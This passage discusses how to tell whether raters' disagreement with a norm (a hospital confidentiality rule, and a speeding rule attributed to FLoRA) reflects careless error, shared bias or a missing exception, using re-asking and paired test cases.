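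The hospital can first check where the mismatch occurs. If it comes mostly from one batch of labels or one way of wording the stories, it is probably an error. If doctors, nurses and patients independently reach the same verdict, it more likely reflects a considered judgement, although people can also share a bias. The hospital can learn more by asking the raters again after showing them the norm and the reasons behind it, retelling the case from the side of the person who confided, and giving them time to think. Raters should mostly revise verdicts they gave carelessly and keep the ones they had thought through.

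The hospital can also test the reasons raters give. If staff say they disclosed moderate harms because the patient had already told a relative, the hospital can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether a relative knows. If staff disclose only when a relative knows, the norm is probably missing an exception. If they disclose equally often either way, they reached their verdict for some other reason and came up with the explanation afterward.

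The same approach would work for FLoRA's speeding rule. A driver might argue that speeding while overtaking shortens the time spent in the oncoming lane. That is a good reason to speed on a two-lane road, but it doesn't apply on a motorway, where nobody overtakes into oncoming traffic. If drivers speed just as much when they overtake on motorways, this reason doesn't explain the habit. If they do it only on two-lane roads, the traffic authorities would have grounds to consider an exception, and could check accident records to see whether faster overtaking is safer.
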